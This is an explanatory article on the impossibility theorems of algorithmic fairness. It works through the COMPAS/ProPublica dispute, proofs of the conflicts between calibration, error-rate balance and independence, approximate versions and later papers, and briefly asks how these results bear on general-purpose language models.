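# Impossibility theorems in algorithmic fairness and whether they apply to general-purpose AI models

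## Risk scores, groups and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions treat groups of people, such as races or sexes, fairly. Much of the field concerns programs that use facts about a person to predict something uncertain, such as whether they will repay a loan or commit another crime. An official or a company then acts on the prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of whether such a system is fair. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers proved that no system can pass all the common tests at once when the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, unless its predictions are perfect. These results are called the impossibility theorems of algorithmic fairness. They arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a piece of software used in American courts, and they describe a system with a single task. It is a separate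 and harder question whether they also constrain a large language model, which people use for thousands of purposes.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that a person's outcome is positive. "Positive" means only that the predicted event happens, whether it is good or bad. In criminal justice a positive outcome is a new offence, while in hiring it is usually success in the job. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that this reversal often causes confusion about which error hurts whom. The system turns scores into decisions by flagging everyone who scores above a threshold. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose outcome is actually positive.

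In an invented population of 1,000 defendants, half are in group A and half are in group B. Each defendant's score is either 0.7 or 0.2, and the threshold lies between the two.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7, reoffends (true positive) | 210 | 70 | 280 |
| Score 0.7, does not reoffend (false positive) | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Score 0.2, reoffends (false negative) | 40 | 80 | 120 |
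| Score 0.2, does not reoffend (true negative) | 160 | 320 | 480 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 9% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 53% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The four kinds of count at the top make up the confusion matrix, and every rate below is calculated from them. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the system flags, here 120 of the 600 who do not reoffend, or 20%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a positive outcome whom it fails to flag, here 120 of the 400 who reoffend, or 30%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people whose outcome is positive, here 280 of 400, or 70%.

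The COMPAS dispute depends on the difference between two denominators. The 120 false positives affect both the FPR and the PPV, but the FPR is a share of everyone who did not reoffend, and the PPV is a share of everyone the system flagged.

### What each group criterion asks for

A group criterion requires one of these quantities to be equal across groups. *Classification* sorts the many published criteria into three families, defined here using the score R, the group A and the outcome Y. Independence requires R to be statistically independent of A. Separation requires R to be independent of A among people with the same outcome, and sufficiency requires Y to be independent of A among people with the same score.

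Demographic parity, the usual form of independence, holds when the same share of each group gets the positive decision. The system in the table fails this test badly, flagging 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Demographic parity addresses the complaint that one group gets harsh decisions more often, or good ones less often, without requiring a judgment about who deserved them. Because it ignores who deserved what, an employer can pass the test by picking carefully from one group and carelessly from another at equal rates, which sets the second group up for a poor record. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), one of the papers that proved an impossibility theorem, sets demographic parity aside as difficult to motivate when the task is predicting crime.

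Error-rate balance, also known as equalized odds, is a separation criterion. It holds when the FPR and the FNR are the same in each group. Someone in group A who would not have reoffended could complain that they had a 36% chance of being flagged, compared with 9% for someone in group B who also would not have reoffended. For scores without a threshold, the corresponding requirement is that people with the same true outcome get the same average score in each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) calls this balance for the negative class when it applies to people who do not reoffend, and balance for the positive class when it applies to those who do. In the table, people who do not reoffend average 0.38 in group A and 0.24 in group B, while those who do reoffend average 0.62 and 0.43. Kleinberg and colleagues observe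 that the non-reoffenders in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

Sufficiency covers two criteria that matter for COMPAS. Predictive parity holds when the PPV is the same in each group, as it is in the table. Calibration within groups is more detailed. It requires that, in each group, a share s of the people given score s turn out positive. The table satisfies this too, since 210 of 300 and 70 of 100 are both 70%, and 40 of 200 and 80 of 400 are both 20%. Both criteria address the complaint that a score means different things for different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if it did, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently by group.

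With only two score values the two criteria nearly coincide, but with more values a tool can satisfy one and not the other. Suppose the flagged people scored either 0.6 or 0.9, with most of those in group A at 0.9 and most of those in group B at 0.6. Every score could then be accurate in both groups while flagged members of group A reoffended more often. Chouldechova uses "calibration" more loosely, requiring only that people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending in each group, whatever that chance is. This suits a tool whose scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities. The difference is small, because *Classification* proves that relabelling the scores turns the looser property into the stricter one.

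### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe, now Equivant. It converts a long questionnaire and some administrative records into scores from 1 to 10, which are labeled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). Broward County in Florida uses it mainly when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

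In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation concluding that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the investigation's methods. ProPublica's reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and merged medium and high scores into a "higher risk" category. Chouldechova later analysed the 6,150 people in the two-year data whose recorded race was Black or white. The figures below are ProPublica's counts for those same people.

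| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had put Black defendants in the higher-risk category nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants.

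Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Its lasting argument was that the right test is predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly passes. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Both sides were counting the same errors but dividing by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, which is 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest and 37% of the 2,174 it flagged. The equivalent figures for white defendants are 23% and 41%, so they fare slightly worse on the second measure.

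*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, made a related criticism of the investigation. It applied the standards that psychologists use for bias in educational tests, under which a given score should predict the same result in each group. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. A regression on the full 1-to-10 score found no significant difference by race. This is calibration in Chouldechova's looser sense, though the rates do not match exactly. The largest gap, among defendants rated low risk, suggests that the label slightly understated the risk of Black defendants.

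Some of the other objections were weaker. Flores and colleagues argued that merging the medium and high categories distorted the result. ProPublica's reporters replied in their *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, because Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had not designed its general recidivism scale for people awaiting trial. That may be right, but the objection seems to apply to Broward County at least as much as to the reporters.

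ProPublica made a mistake too. Its response cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk label raises the odds of a new arrest. These were larger for white defendants (2.23 against 1.61), and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own counts show the opposite, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants reoffending, compared with 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants. The label raised the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

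Neither side had recognised that their factual claims were compatible. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at every high-risk cutoff of 4 or more, but that its error rates were unequal at all cutoffs, including the stricter one some critics preferred. She then proved that an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates when the groups' base rates differ, as they did here (51% and 39%). Northpointe therefore could not have equalised the error rates without giving up the predictive parity it was defending.

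The data, which have become a standard benchmark in the field, contain a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the two-year file left out people screened after 1 April 2014 if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, so it includes 998 reoffenders who should not be there. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black and 30% for white defendants, and the PPVs fall to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore too high, and predictive parity holds slightly less well than it first appeared, but it still conflicts with equal error rates.

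The other caution is that the data record arrests, which reflect what the police did as well as what the defendant did. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are partly an artefact of policing, and so is any calibration against them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces most of COMPAS's bias to the rearrest data and adds that using the tool increases that bias.

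### The same conflict, fifty years earlier

These ideas had precedents in earlier research on test fairness, which Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) document in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers began to ask whether admissions and hiring tests discriminated. T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if predictions from a common regression line are consistently too high or too low for one group, an idea close to calibration. Thorndike objected in 1971 that this ignored how errors are distributed when groups have different base rates, and proposed instead that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed be the same in each group. That same year Darlington restated both ideas as correlations and proved that they conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership. These are essentially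 the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later. By 1976 the literature contained equal true positive rates, equal PPVs and full error-rate balance, all under other names. The work then largely stopped. Several researchers had concluded that choosing between criteria meant choosing between values, which statistics could not settle. Cole, who had proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, wrote in 2001 that the field had never agreed on a method for deciding whether a test is fair.

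### Why general-purpose models reopen the question

COMPAS in Broward County has a specific task, outcome, population and division into groups. Together these make up a setting of use, which determines what a group criterion measures. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is one that its developer releases without listing its tasks in advance. One customer might use it to rank loan applicants and another to draft letters. The model has no base rate of its own, because a base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a population. It also has no false positive rate until someone chooses a task and a threshold, and it is not obvious what a false positive would be for a drafted letter.

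The test designers had faced a milder version of this. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that test makers may not know in advance which populations will take a test or how many places a college will have. Cleary, who worked for Educational Testing Service, treated fairness as a property of the test, while Thorndike treated it as a property of how the scores are used. Their disagreement matters for a model with open-ended uses because it affects whether the model itself can be called fair, or only particular uses of it.

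It also matters which of three claims is at issue. The first is that the theorems of 2016 and 2017 still apply whenever somebody uses a general-purpose model to score people for a single task. The second is that there are new theorems about many tasks at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Lechner and colleagues that no set of features can be fair for every task that others later build on it. The third and strongest claim is that no general-purpose model can be fair at all, which does not follow from either of the others without further premises about what fairness requires.

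## The impossibility theorems and why they hold

Whether the 2016 and 2017 theorems constrain a general-purpose model depends on exactly what they prove. The proofs are short and use only counting people and taking averages.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have a positive outcome and (1 − p)N have a negative one. A classifier catches a share 1 − FNR of the positives, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. Among the people it flags, a share PPV are true positives and the other 1 − PPV are false positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with a negative outcome gives the false positive rate:

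FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova states this identity without deriving it and builds her result on it. The identity only rearranges the four counts in the confusion matrix, so it holds for any classifier that has at least one true positive. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds of a positive outcome, or the number of positives in the group for each negative, and it doesn't depend on the classifier. If a classifier makes some false positives and has the same PPV and FNR in two groups with different odds, its false positive rates must differ in the same ratio as the odds.

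Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both. In group A, the tool catches 350 of the 500 positives. Since 70% of its flags are right, it must flag 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 150 out of 500 negatives, or 30%. In group B, it catches 210 of the 300 positives and flags 300 people, 90 of them wrongly. Group B has 700 negatives, so its false positive rate is about 12.9%. The rates differ because the tool makes three wrong flags for every seven right ones in both groups. Group A has more positives, so it gets more right flags and therefore more wrong ones, which are spread over fewer negatives.

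A designer can change which of the three rates differs between these two groups but cannot make all three equal. Each of the three tools in the table equalises two of the rates.

| What the tool equalises | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B | PPV, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 30% and 12.9% | 30% and 30% | 70% and 70% |
| PPV and FPR | 12.9% and 12.9% | 70% and 30% | 70% and 70% |
| FPR and FNR | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 70% and 50% |

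To lower group A's false positive rate to group B's without changing the PPV, the tool has to make fewer correct flags as well as fewer wrong ones. Wrong flags in group A fall from 150 to about 64, but correct flags fall from 350 to 150, so the tool misses 70% of the group's positives. If the tool instead equalises both error rates across the groups, half of its flags in group B are wrong.

The same arithmetic shows how much of the COMPAS disparity follows from the base rates. Base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants correspond to odds of about 1.04 and 0.64. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both races, its false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. The rest of the disparity arose because COMPAS flagged a smaller share of the white defendants who were arrested again, which also lowered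 their false positive rate. With Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, the odds alone give a ratio of nearly 1.8. The base rates therefore seem to account for most, but not quite all, of the gap that ProPublica reported.

Chouldechova's result has a small exception besides perfect prediction. Suppose a tool never flags anyone with a negative outcome but catches only 40% of the positives in each group. In both groups, its PPV is 100%, its FPR is zero and its FNR is 60%. It therefore satisfies predictive parity and error-rate balance, whatever the base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the only other exception is a tool with no true positives. *Classification* rules out these two exceptions by also requiring equal negative predictive values, meaning that the same share of unflagged people in each group turn out negative. With the base rates above, the tool that catches 40%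 of positives fails this requirement, since 62.5% of the people it leaves unflagged in group A are negative, compared with 79.5% in group B.

### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions at a threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion theorem about the scores themselves. In their model, each person has a record containing everything the scorer knows about them. The scorer assigns people to bins based on their records, possibly with some randomness, and gives everyone in a bin the same score. If the scores satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class, either the groups have equal base rates or the records allow perfect prediction.

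The proof begins with calibration, which means that if a bin with score s contains n members of a group, sn of them have a positive outcome. Their scores also add up to sn, because each member has score s, so the group's total score in that bin equals its number of positives there. This holds for every bin, so the group's total score across all bins equals its total number of positives, and its average score equals its base rate p.

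Next, let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average score of people with a positive outcome. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Within a group, a share 1 − p of the members average x and a share p average y, and the overall average is p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

Collecting the terms in p gives x = p(1 + x − y). This equation holds in each group, with that group's base rate but the same x and y. If the base rates are p₁ and p₂, subtracting one equation from the other leaves (p₁ − p₂)(1 + x − y) = 0. When the base rates differ, 1 + x − y must be zero, so x = 0 and therefore y = 1. Since no score lies below 0 or above 1, an average of 0 means that everyone with a negative outcome scored exactly 0, and an average of 1 means that everyone with a positive outcome scored exactly 1. The scores are therefore perfect predictions.

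The same equation can also be written as x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y), using the odds that appear in Chouldechova's identity, which makes the cause of the conflict easier to see. Calibration fixes a group's total score at one point per positive. If the positives average less than a full point, the negatives receive the rest. A group with many positives and few negatives has more left over and fewer people to share it, so its negatives have higher scores. In the invented population of 1,000 defendants, reoffenders in group A average 0.62, which is 0.38 short of a full point. The group has one reoffender for every non-reoffender, so the non-reoffenders average 0.38. Reoffenders in group B fall short by 0.57, but there are only three of them for every seven non-reoffenders, so the non-reoffenders average 0.24.

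### Perfect prediction and equal base rates

Perfect predictions meet all three conditions whatever the base rates, since every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. They are possible only if everyone with the same record has the same outcome, which depends on what the records contain, not on the scorer's skill. Kleinberg and colleagues prove their theorem for a scorer who already knows the true share of positives for every record, so a better algorithm or a larger training set cannot avoid it while two people with the same record can have different outcomes. More informative records would help, but they are unlikely to show whether the police will arrest someone in the next two years.

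When the base rates are equal, the equation is the same for both groups, and many pairs of x and y satisfy it. Giving everybody the shared base rate as a score always meets all three conditions, but those scores can't be used to tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues then ask which of the scores that meet the conditions are the most accurate.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it. Suppose half of each group has a positive outcome. A tool gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.5. In the second group, where it has better information, it gives half the people 0.9 and half 0.1. Calibration holds in both groups, but the average score among people with a negative outcome is 0.5 in the first group and 0.18 in the second. This gap arises because the tool has better information about one group than the other. The theorem does not make the gap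 unavoidable, and better information could reduce it.

### Any method of scoring

Both proofs use only the scores and the outcomes, so they apply whether the scores come from a judge's experience, a points system on a paper form or a neural network. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that their result applies equally to algorithms and to systems of human decision-makers. A court that dropped COMPAS and went back to relying on judges would still face the conflict, though it would probably be harder to see because judges do not usually write down a probability for each defendant.

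The theorem holds whether or not the scores use group membership. In the model, a score depends only on a person's record, but the record can include their group, and the proof is the same either way. The reason the base rates differ doesn't matter either. The criteria conflict in the same way whether the gap comes from real differences in behaviour, differences in policing or errors in the data.

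### Any two of the three families

The conflict extends beyond calibration and error rates. *Classification* proves that when base rates differ, any two of independence, separation and sufficiency are incompatible, except in degenerate cases. Matsui Smola and Smola give a short proof for all three pairs using the law of total expectation. Within a group with base rate p, the law states that the average of any quantity equals p times its average among the positives plus 1 − p times its average among the negatives.

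Separation requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR, which is 1 − FNR) and the same FPR at every threshold. In a group with base rate p, the share of people who score above a given threshold is FPR + p(TPR − FPR). Independence requires that share to be equal across groups, which is possible with different base rates only if TPR = FPR. If the two rates match at every threshold, positives and negatives have the same distribution of scores, so the score contains no information about the outcome. For example, the tool in the last row of the table has equal error rates across groups and flags 50% of group A and 42% of group B. The gap of 8 percentage points is the 20-point gap in base rates multiplied by 0.4, the difference between a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%. If the error rates stay equal across groups, the gap can shrink only if the tool becomes less informative.

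*Classification* points out that this argument needs an outcome with only two values. Suppose there are three: no offence, a minor offence and a serious one. A tool flags nobody in the first category, half the people in the second and everyone in the third, whatever their group, so it satisfies separation. The three outcomes occur in proportions of 25%, 50% and 25% in one group, and 50%, 0% and 50% in the other. The tool therefore flags half of each group, which satisfies independence, and it is still informative about the outcome.

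Independence and sufficiency conflict more sharply, because no score can satisfy both when base rates differ, however accurate it is. Under sufficiency, the share of positives among people with score s, written f(s), is the same in both groups. Averaging f(s) over everyone in a group gives that group's base rate. Under independence, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the averages, and therefore the base rates, must be equal. Even a perfect predictor violates independence, since it flags 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

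For separation and sufficiency, the proof reduces to the argument about x and y. Replacing each score s with f(s) produces calibrated scores, and separation ensures that their averages among positives and among negatives match across groups. The new scores must then be 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative. The original scores can take other values and still predict perfectly, as in an apparent counterexample from *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024). In that example, every positive scores 0.8 and every negative scores 0.75, which satisfies both criteria at different base rates. Anyone who knows what the two values mean can read each person's outcome from the score.

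Nielsen and Stewart are more persuasive about terminology. They show that researchers use "equalized odds" for three different conditions, which has led some writers to misreport the theorems. The first, separation, requires the whole distribution of scores among people with the same outcome to match across groups. The second, the pair of balance conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, requires only the average scores to match. The third, used in Chouldechova's result, requires error rates to match at a particular threshold. Separation implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. For example, if half the positives in one group score 1/3 and half score 2/3, while all the positives in another group score 1/2, the averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.4 misses half the positives in the first group and none in the second. The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg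 and colleagues are therefore separate results, although the same odds appear in both. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) uses "separation" in another sense, to mean perfect prediction, when stating the exceptions to the theorem.

Sufficiency also tends to arise without anyone trying to achieve it. *Classification* shows that the most accurate score possible from a given set of features is calibrated for every group that those features identify. When base rates differ and the outcome is uncertain, such a score will generally violate separation. Unequal error rates alone therefore do not prove that a developer made a mistake or intended to discriminate.

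### Weaker forms of calibration

Calibration requires scores to be accurate as well as to treat groups alike. Accuracy is arguably not a matter of fairness, so one might suspect that calibration causes the impossibility by demanding too much. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) tested a weaker condition in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Base rate tracking requires only that a group's average score minus its base rate be the same for every group. In one of their examples, six people are split into two groups with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3. Everyone in the higher-risk group scores 5/6 and everyone in the lower-risk group scores 1/2. Both averages are too high by 1/6, so the scores satisfy base rate tracking even though they are not calibrated.

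The weaker condition conflicts with the two balance conditions just as calibration does. If the average score is off by the same amount c in both groups, the equation becomes (1 − p)x + py = p + c. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes c and again leaves (p₁ − p₂)(1 + x − y) = 0. Since x and y lie between 0 and 1, the only solution when the base rates differ is x = 0 and y = 1.

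Stewart and colleagues also claim, without including a proof, that the result holds if base rate tracking compares ratios instead of differences. This version needs another exception. A tool that flags 40% of positives and no negatives in every group has equal error rates, and its average score in each group is 0.4 times the base rate, so it meets both criteria even though it misses 60% of positives.

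Weakening the error-rate condition instead is of limited help. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) required only that a weighted sum of the two error rates match across groups, and found that even this was problematic to combine with calibration. Nielsen and Stewart found a weaker form of calibration, which they call spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates. It requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. But any yes-or-no classifier that flags some but not all members of each group meets this condition, because its scores are 0 and 1. Nielsen and Stewart accept that spanning is weak on its own and propose it only as one requirement among several.

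### What the theorems do not rule out

Each of the conflicting criteria can be met on its own. A sufficiently accurate score can be calibrated in every group, and a decision-maker can equalise error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, randomising some decisions if necessary. Choosing the same share of each group achieves demographic parity. The theorems rule out only certain combinations, and only when a single output must meet both criteria for fixed outcomes. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) instead applies calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions based on them, and shows that both can sometimes be met. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that predictive parity and error-rate balance can hold together when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Kleinberg and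 colleagues extend their theorem to criteria that hold only approximately, so allowing a small tolerance does not by itself avoid the conflict.

An impossibility theorem implies that every procedure is unfair only if a fair procedure must satisfy both of the conflicting criteria, and no theorem about counts and averages can establish that. Stewart and colleagues instead conclude from their own result that base rate tracking and equal error rates cannot both be necessary for fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend neither side, and conclude only that, outside the two exceptions, any assignment of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". Such a criticism may still be mistaken if fairness does not require the criterion behind it.

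## How much unfairness remains when the criteria hold only roughly

The theorems of 2016 and 2017 concern criteria that hold exactly. Anyone auditing a real risk score would probably accept gaps of a few percentage points, so it matters how large the gaps have to be. Their minimum size depends mainly on how far apart the groups' base rates are and how accurate the predictions are.

### What the approximate theorem leaves open

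Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose a score meets calibration within groups and both balance conditions to within a relative error ε, so that ε = 0.05 lets one group's average score exceed the other's by 5%. Then either the base rates differ by at most some amount f(ε), or prediction is nearly perfect, in the sense that people with a positive outcome average at least 1 − f(ε) in each group. The theorem states only that f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. A formula appears in the proof:

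f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

At a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32. Any two groups whose base rates differ by less than about 32 percentage points then satisfy the theorem's conclusion, however poor the scores are. For base rates of 51% and 39%, as in the COMPAS data, the theorem rules nothing out unless the tolerance is about 1% or lower.

The proof gives a looser bound than it needs to. For base rates of 50% and 30%, working through the same algebra directly shows that a 5% tolerance requires people with a positive outcome to have an average score of at least 0.8 in both groups. In the invented population of 1,000 defendants, their average scores are 0.62 and 0.43. A relative tolerance of 5% is also stricter than it sounds, since it allows a gap of only 0.015 on an average score of 0.3.

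### The accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the inequality with an equation. They assume that the score is globally calibrated, meaning that of all the people given score s, with the groups pooled, a share s turn out positive. This is weaker than calibration within groups, because errors in opposite directions for two groups can cancel in the pool. For any such score and a yes-or-no outcome:

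weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

Miscalibration at a given score is how much more often members of group A with that score turn out positive than members of group B with the same score. Imbalance for a given outcome is how much higher group A's average score is than group B's among people with that outcome. Each gap is weighted by the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of those people in group A. A gap therefore adds little to the sum when few people have that score or outcome, or when nearly all of them belong to one group.

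On the right, the mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a positive as 1 and a negative as 0. The difference in group share is group A's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the "total unfairness budget".

In the proof, let C be the covariance between the outcome and membership of group A, and let S be the covariance between the score and membership. Weighted miscalibration equals C − S, the part of the groups' difference in outcomes that the score misses. Weighted imbalance equals S − (y − x)C, where y and x are the average scores of all positives and all negatives. Adding the two removes S and leaves C(1 + x − y), which contains the same factor that had to be zero in the exact theorem. Under global calibration, this expression equals the mean squared error times the difference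 in group share. If miscalibration and imbalance are zero everywhere, this product must be zero, so the exact theorem is a special case.

Take two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 30%. Group A supplies 62.5% of the positives and 41.7% of the negatives, a difference of 0.208. A score with a mean squared error of 0.20 has a total of about 0.042 (0.208 × 0.20). Giving everyone the overall base rate of 0.4 would produce an error of 0.24. If the score is calibrated within groups and the imbalance is the same for positives and negatives, the groups' average scores differ by about 17 points among people with the same outcome. Under the same conditions, halving the mean squared error would also halve this gap.

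The table applies the identity to two tools from earlier sections, the calibrated score for the invented population and the classifier with 30% error rates in both groups. Both are used on groups with these base rates. Since a classifier has no scores, Elzayn and Goldin give each flagged person a score equal to the overall share of flagged people who are positive (here 61%), and do the same for unflagged people (22%).

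| | Calibrated in each group | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.180 | 0.203 |
| Gap in average score among positives | 19 points, adding 0.018 | 0 |
| Gap in average score among negatives | 14 points, adding 0.020 | 0 |
| Gap in outcomes at the higher score | 0 | 20 points, adding 0.023 |
| Gap in outcomes at the lower score | 0 | 14 points, adding 0.019 |
| Total | 0.038 | 0.042 |

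The same calculation on ProPublica's COMPAS counts, with the higher-risk label treated as a classifier, gives a mean squared error of 0.226 and a total unfairness of 0.026. The gaps of 20 and 21 points in the error rates account for 56% of that total. The other 44% is miscalibration, mostly from the gap in rearrest rates among defendants rated low risk. This differs from the usual description of COMPAS as calibrated but unequal in its errors. The error-rate gaps contribute less than their size suggests because the label isn't very informative. The rearrest rate is 62% among defendants with the label and 32% among those without it, and the identity multiplies the error-rate gaps by the difference, 0.30.

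### Gaps that cancel

The gaps in the identity have signs, so a gap against one group can offset a gap against the other. This happens with the earlier tool, which scores everyone in the first group 0.5 and everyone in the second 0.9 or 0.1. Negatives in the first group score 32 points higher on average than negatives in the second, and positives score 32 points lower. The total is zero, as it must be when base rates are equal, but the score is badly unbalanced. A small total therefore doesn't show that the gaps are small, although a large total does show that at least one of them is large.

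Elzayn and Goldin say they are not claiming that such offsets are ethically acceptable, but they conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements because greater accuracy shrinks the total. That conclusion seems too strong. If the tool had scored everyone in both groups 0.5, it would have had no gaps and a mean squared error of 0.25. Better information about the second group alone reduces the error to 0.17 and creates both 32-point gaps. Greater accuracy lowers the unavoidable unfairness, but it may or may not lower the unfairness a tool actually has.

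Their experiments used the COMPAS data and three other standard datasets, on income, credit and bank marketing. In the first experiment, they trained four types of model without the group variable (race, for COMPAS), added features step by step, and recalibrated each model. The total fell as the error fell, staying close to the predicted line. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that finite samples and sorting scores into 20 bins cause little deviation from it.

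In the second, more informative experiment, Elzayn and Goldin applied fairness methods from two widely used software libraries. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they also tended to increase total unfairness because they made the predictions less accurate. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised a COMPAS model for imbalance, the imbalance fell, but miscalibration and total unfairness both rose. Penalising only the gap among reoffenders moved the gap among non-reoffenders so far that it changed sign.

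### The case that rough fairness is easy

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorems matter much less in practice than researchers have assumed. They let each of the three rates in Chouldechova's identity (PPV, FPR and FNR) differ between two groups by up to a fixed number of percentage points. They then counted the combinations of rates, in whole percentage points, that satisfied the identity for base rates from 1% to 99%. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

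Bell and colleagues call these combinations "feasible models", but each is only a set of numbers that satisfies an equation. Whether anyone could train a model with those rates depends on the data.

They also derive a formula for the share of possible error rates that stay within tolerance when accuracy replaces PPV as the third measure. The share is 75% for a 5-point tolerance and a 20-point gap in base rates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because equal accuracy doesn't conflict with equal error rates the way equal PPV does. The classifier with 30% error rates in both groups is 70% accurate in both, whatever their base rates, although its PPVs are unequal.

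Bell and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets: Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes screening in Bangladesh and the American Community Survey. These gave 32 pairs of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. For each pair, they asked whether an organisation with only k places could choose k people so that the ratio of each rate between groups stayed between 0.8 and 1.2. They capped PPV at 70%, so the lists were not perfect predictions.

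Such a list existed at every size in 15 of the 32 pairs, at some sizes in another 14, and at no size in the remaining three. Many of these tests were fairly easy, though, since the base rates differed by less than 10 points in 24 of the 32 pairs.

The gap between base rates in percentage points is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Bell and colleagues noticed that base rates near 50% are easier to reconcile. This follows from Chouldechova's identity, which depends on the odds. Base rates of 50% and 40% have odds that differ by a factor of 1.5, while for 20% and 10% the factor is 2.25. One of the three failures had a gap of only 6 points, between 4% of female and 11% of male students in the Ukrainian language examination, but the odds differed by a factor of 2.7. Another task had a 21-point gap between racial groups and odds that differed by a factor of 2.4, yet it had suitable lists covering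 anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people.

The main reason to discount the result is that the search for lists used the true outcomes. It shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model could find it from the available features. Bell and colleagues accept this and leave finding such models to later work.

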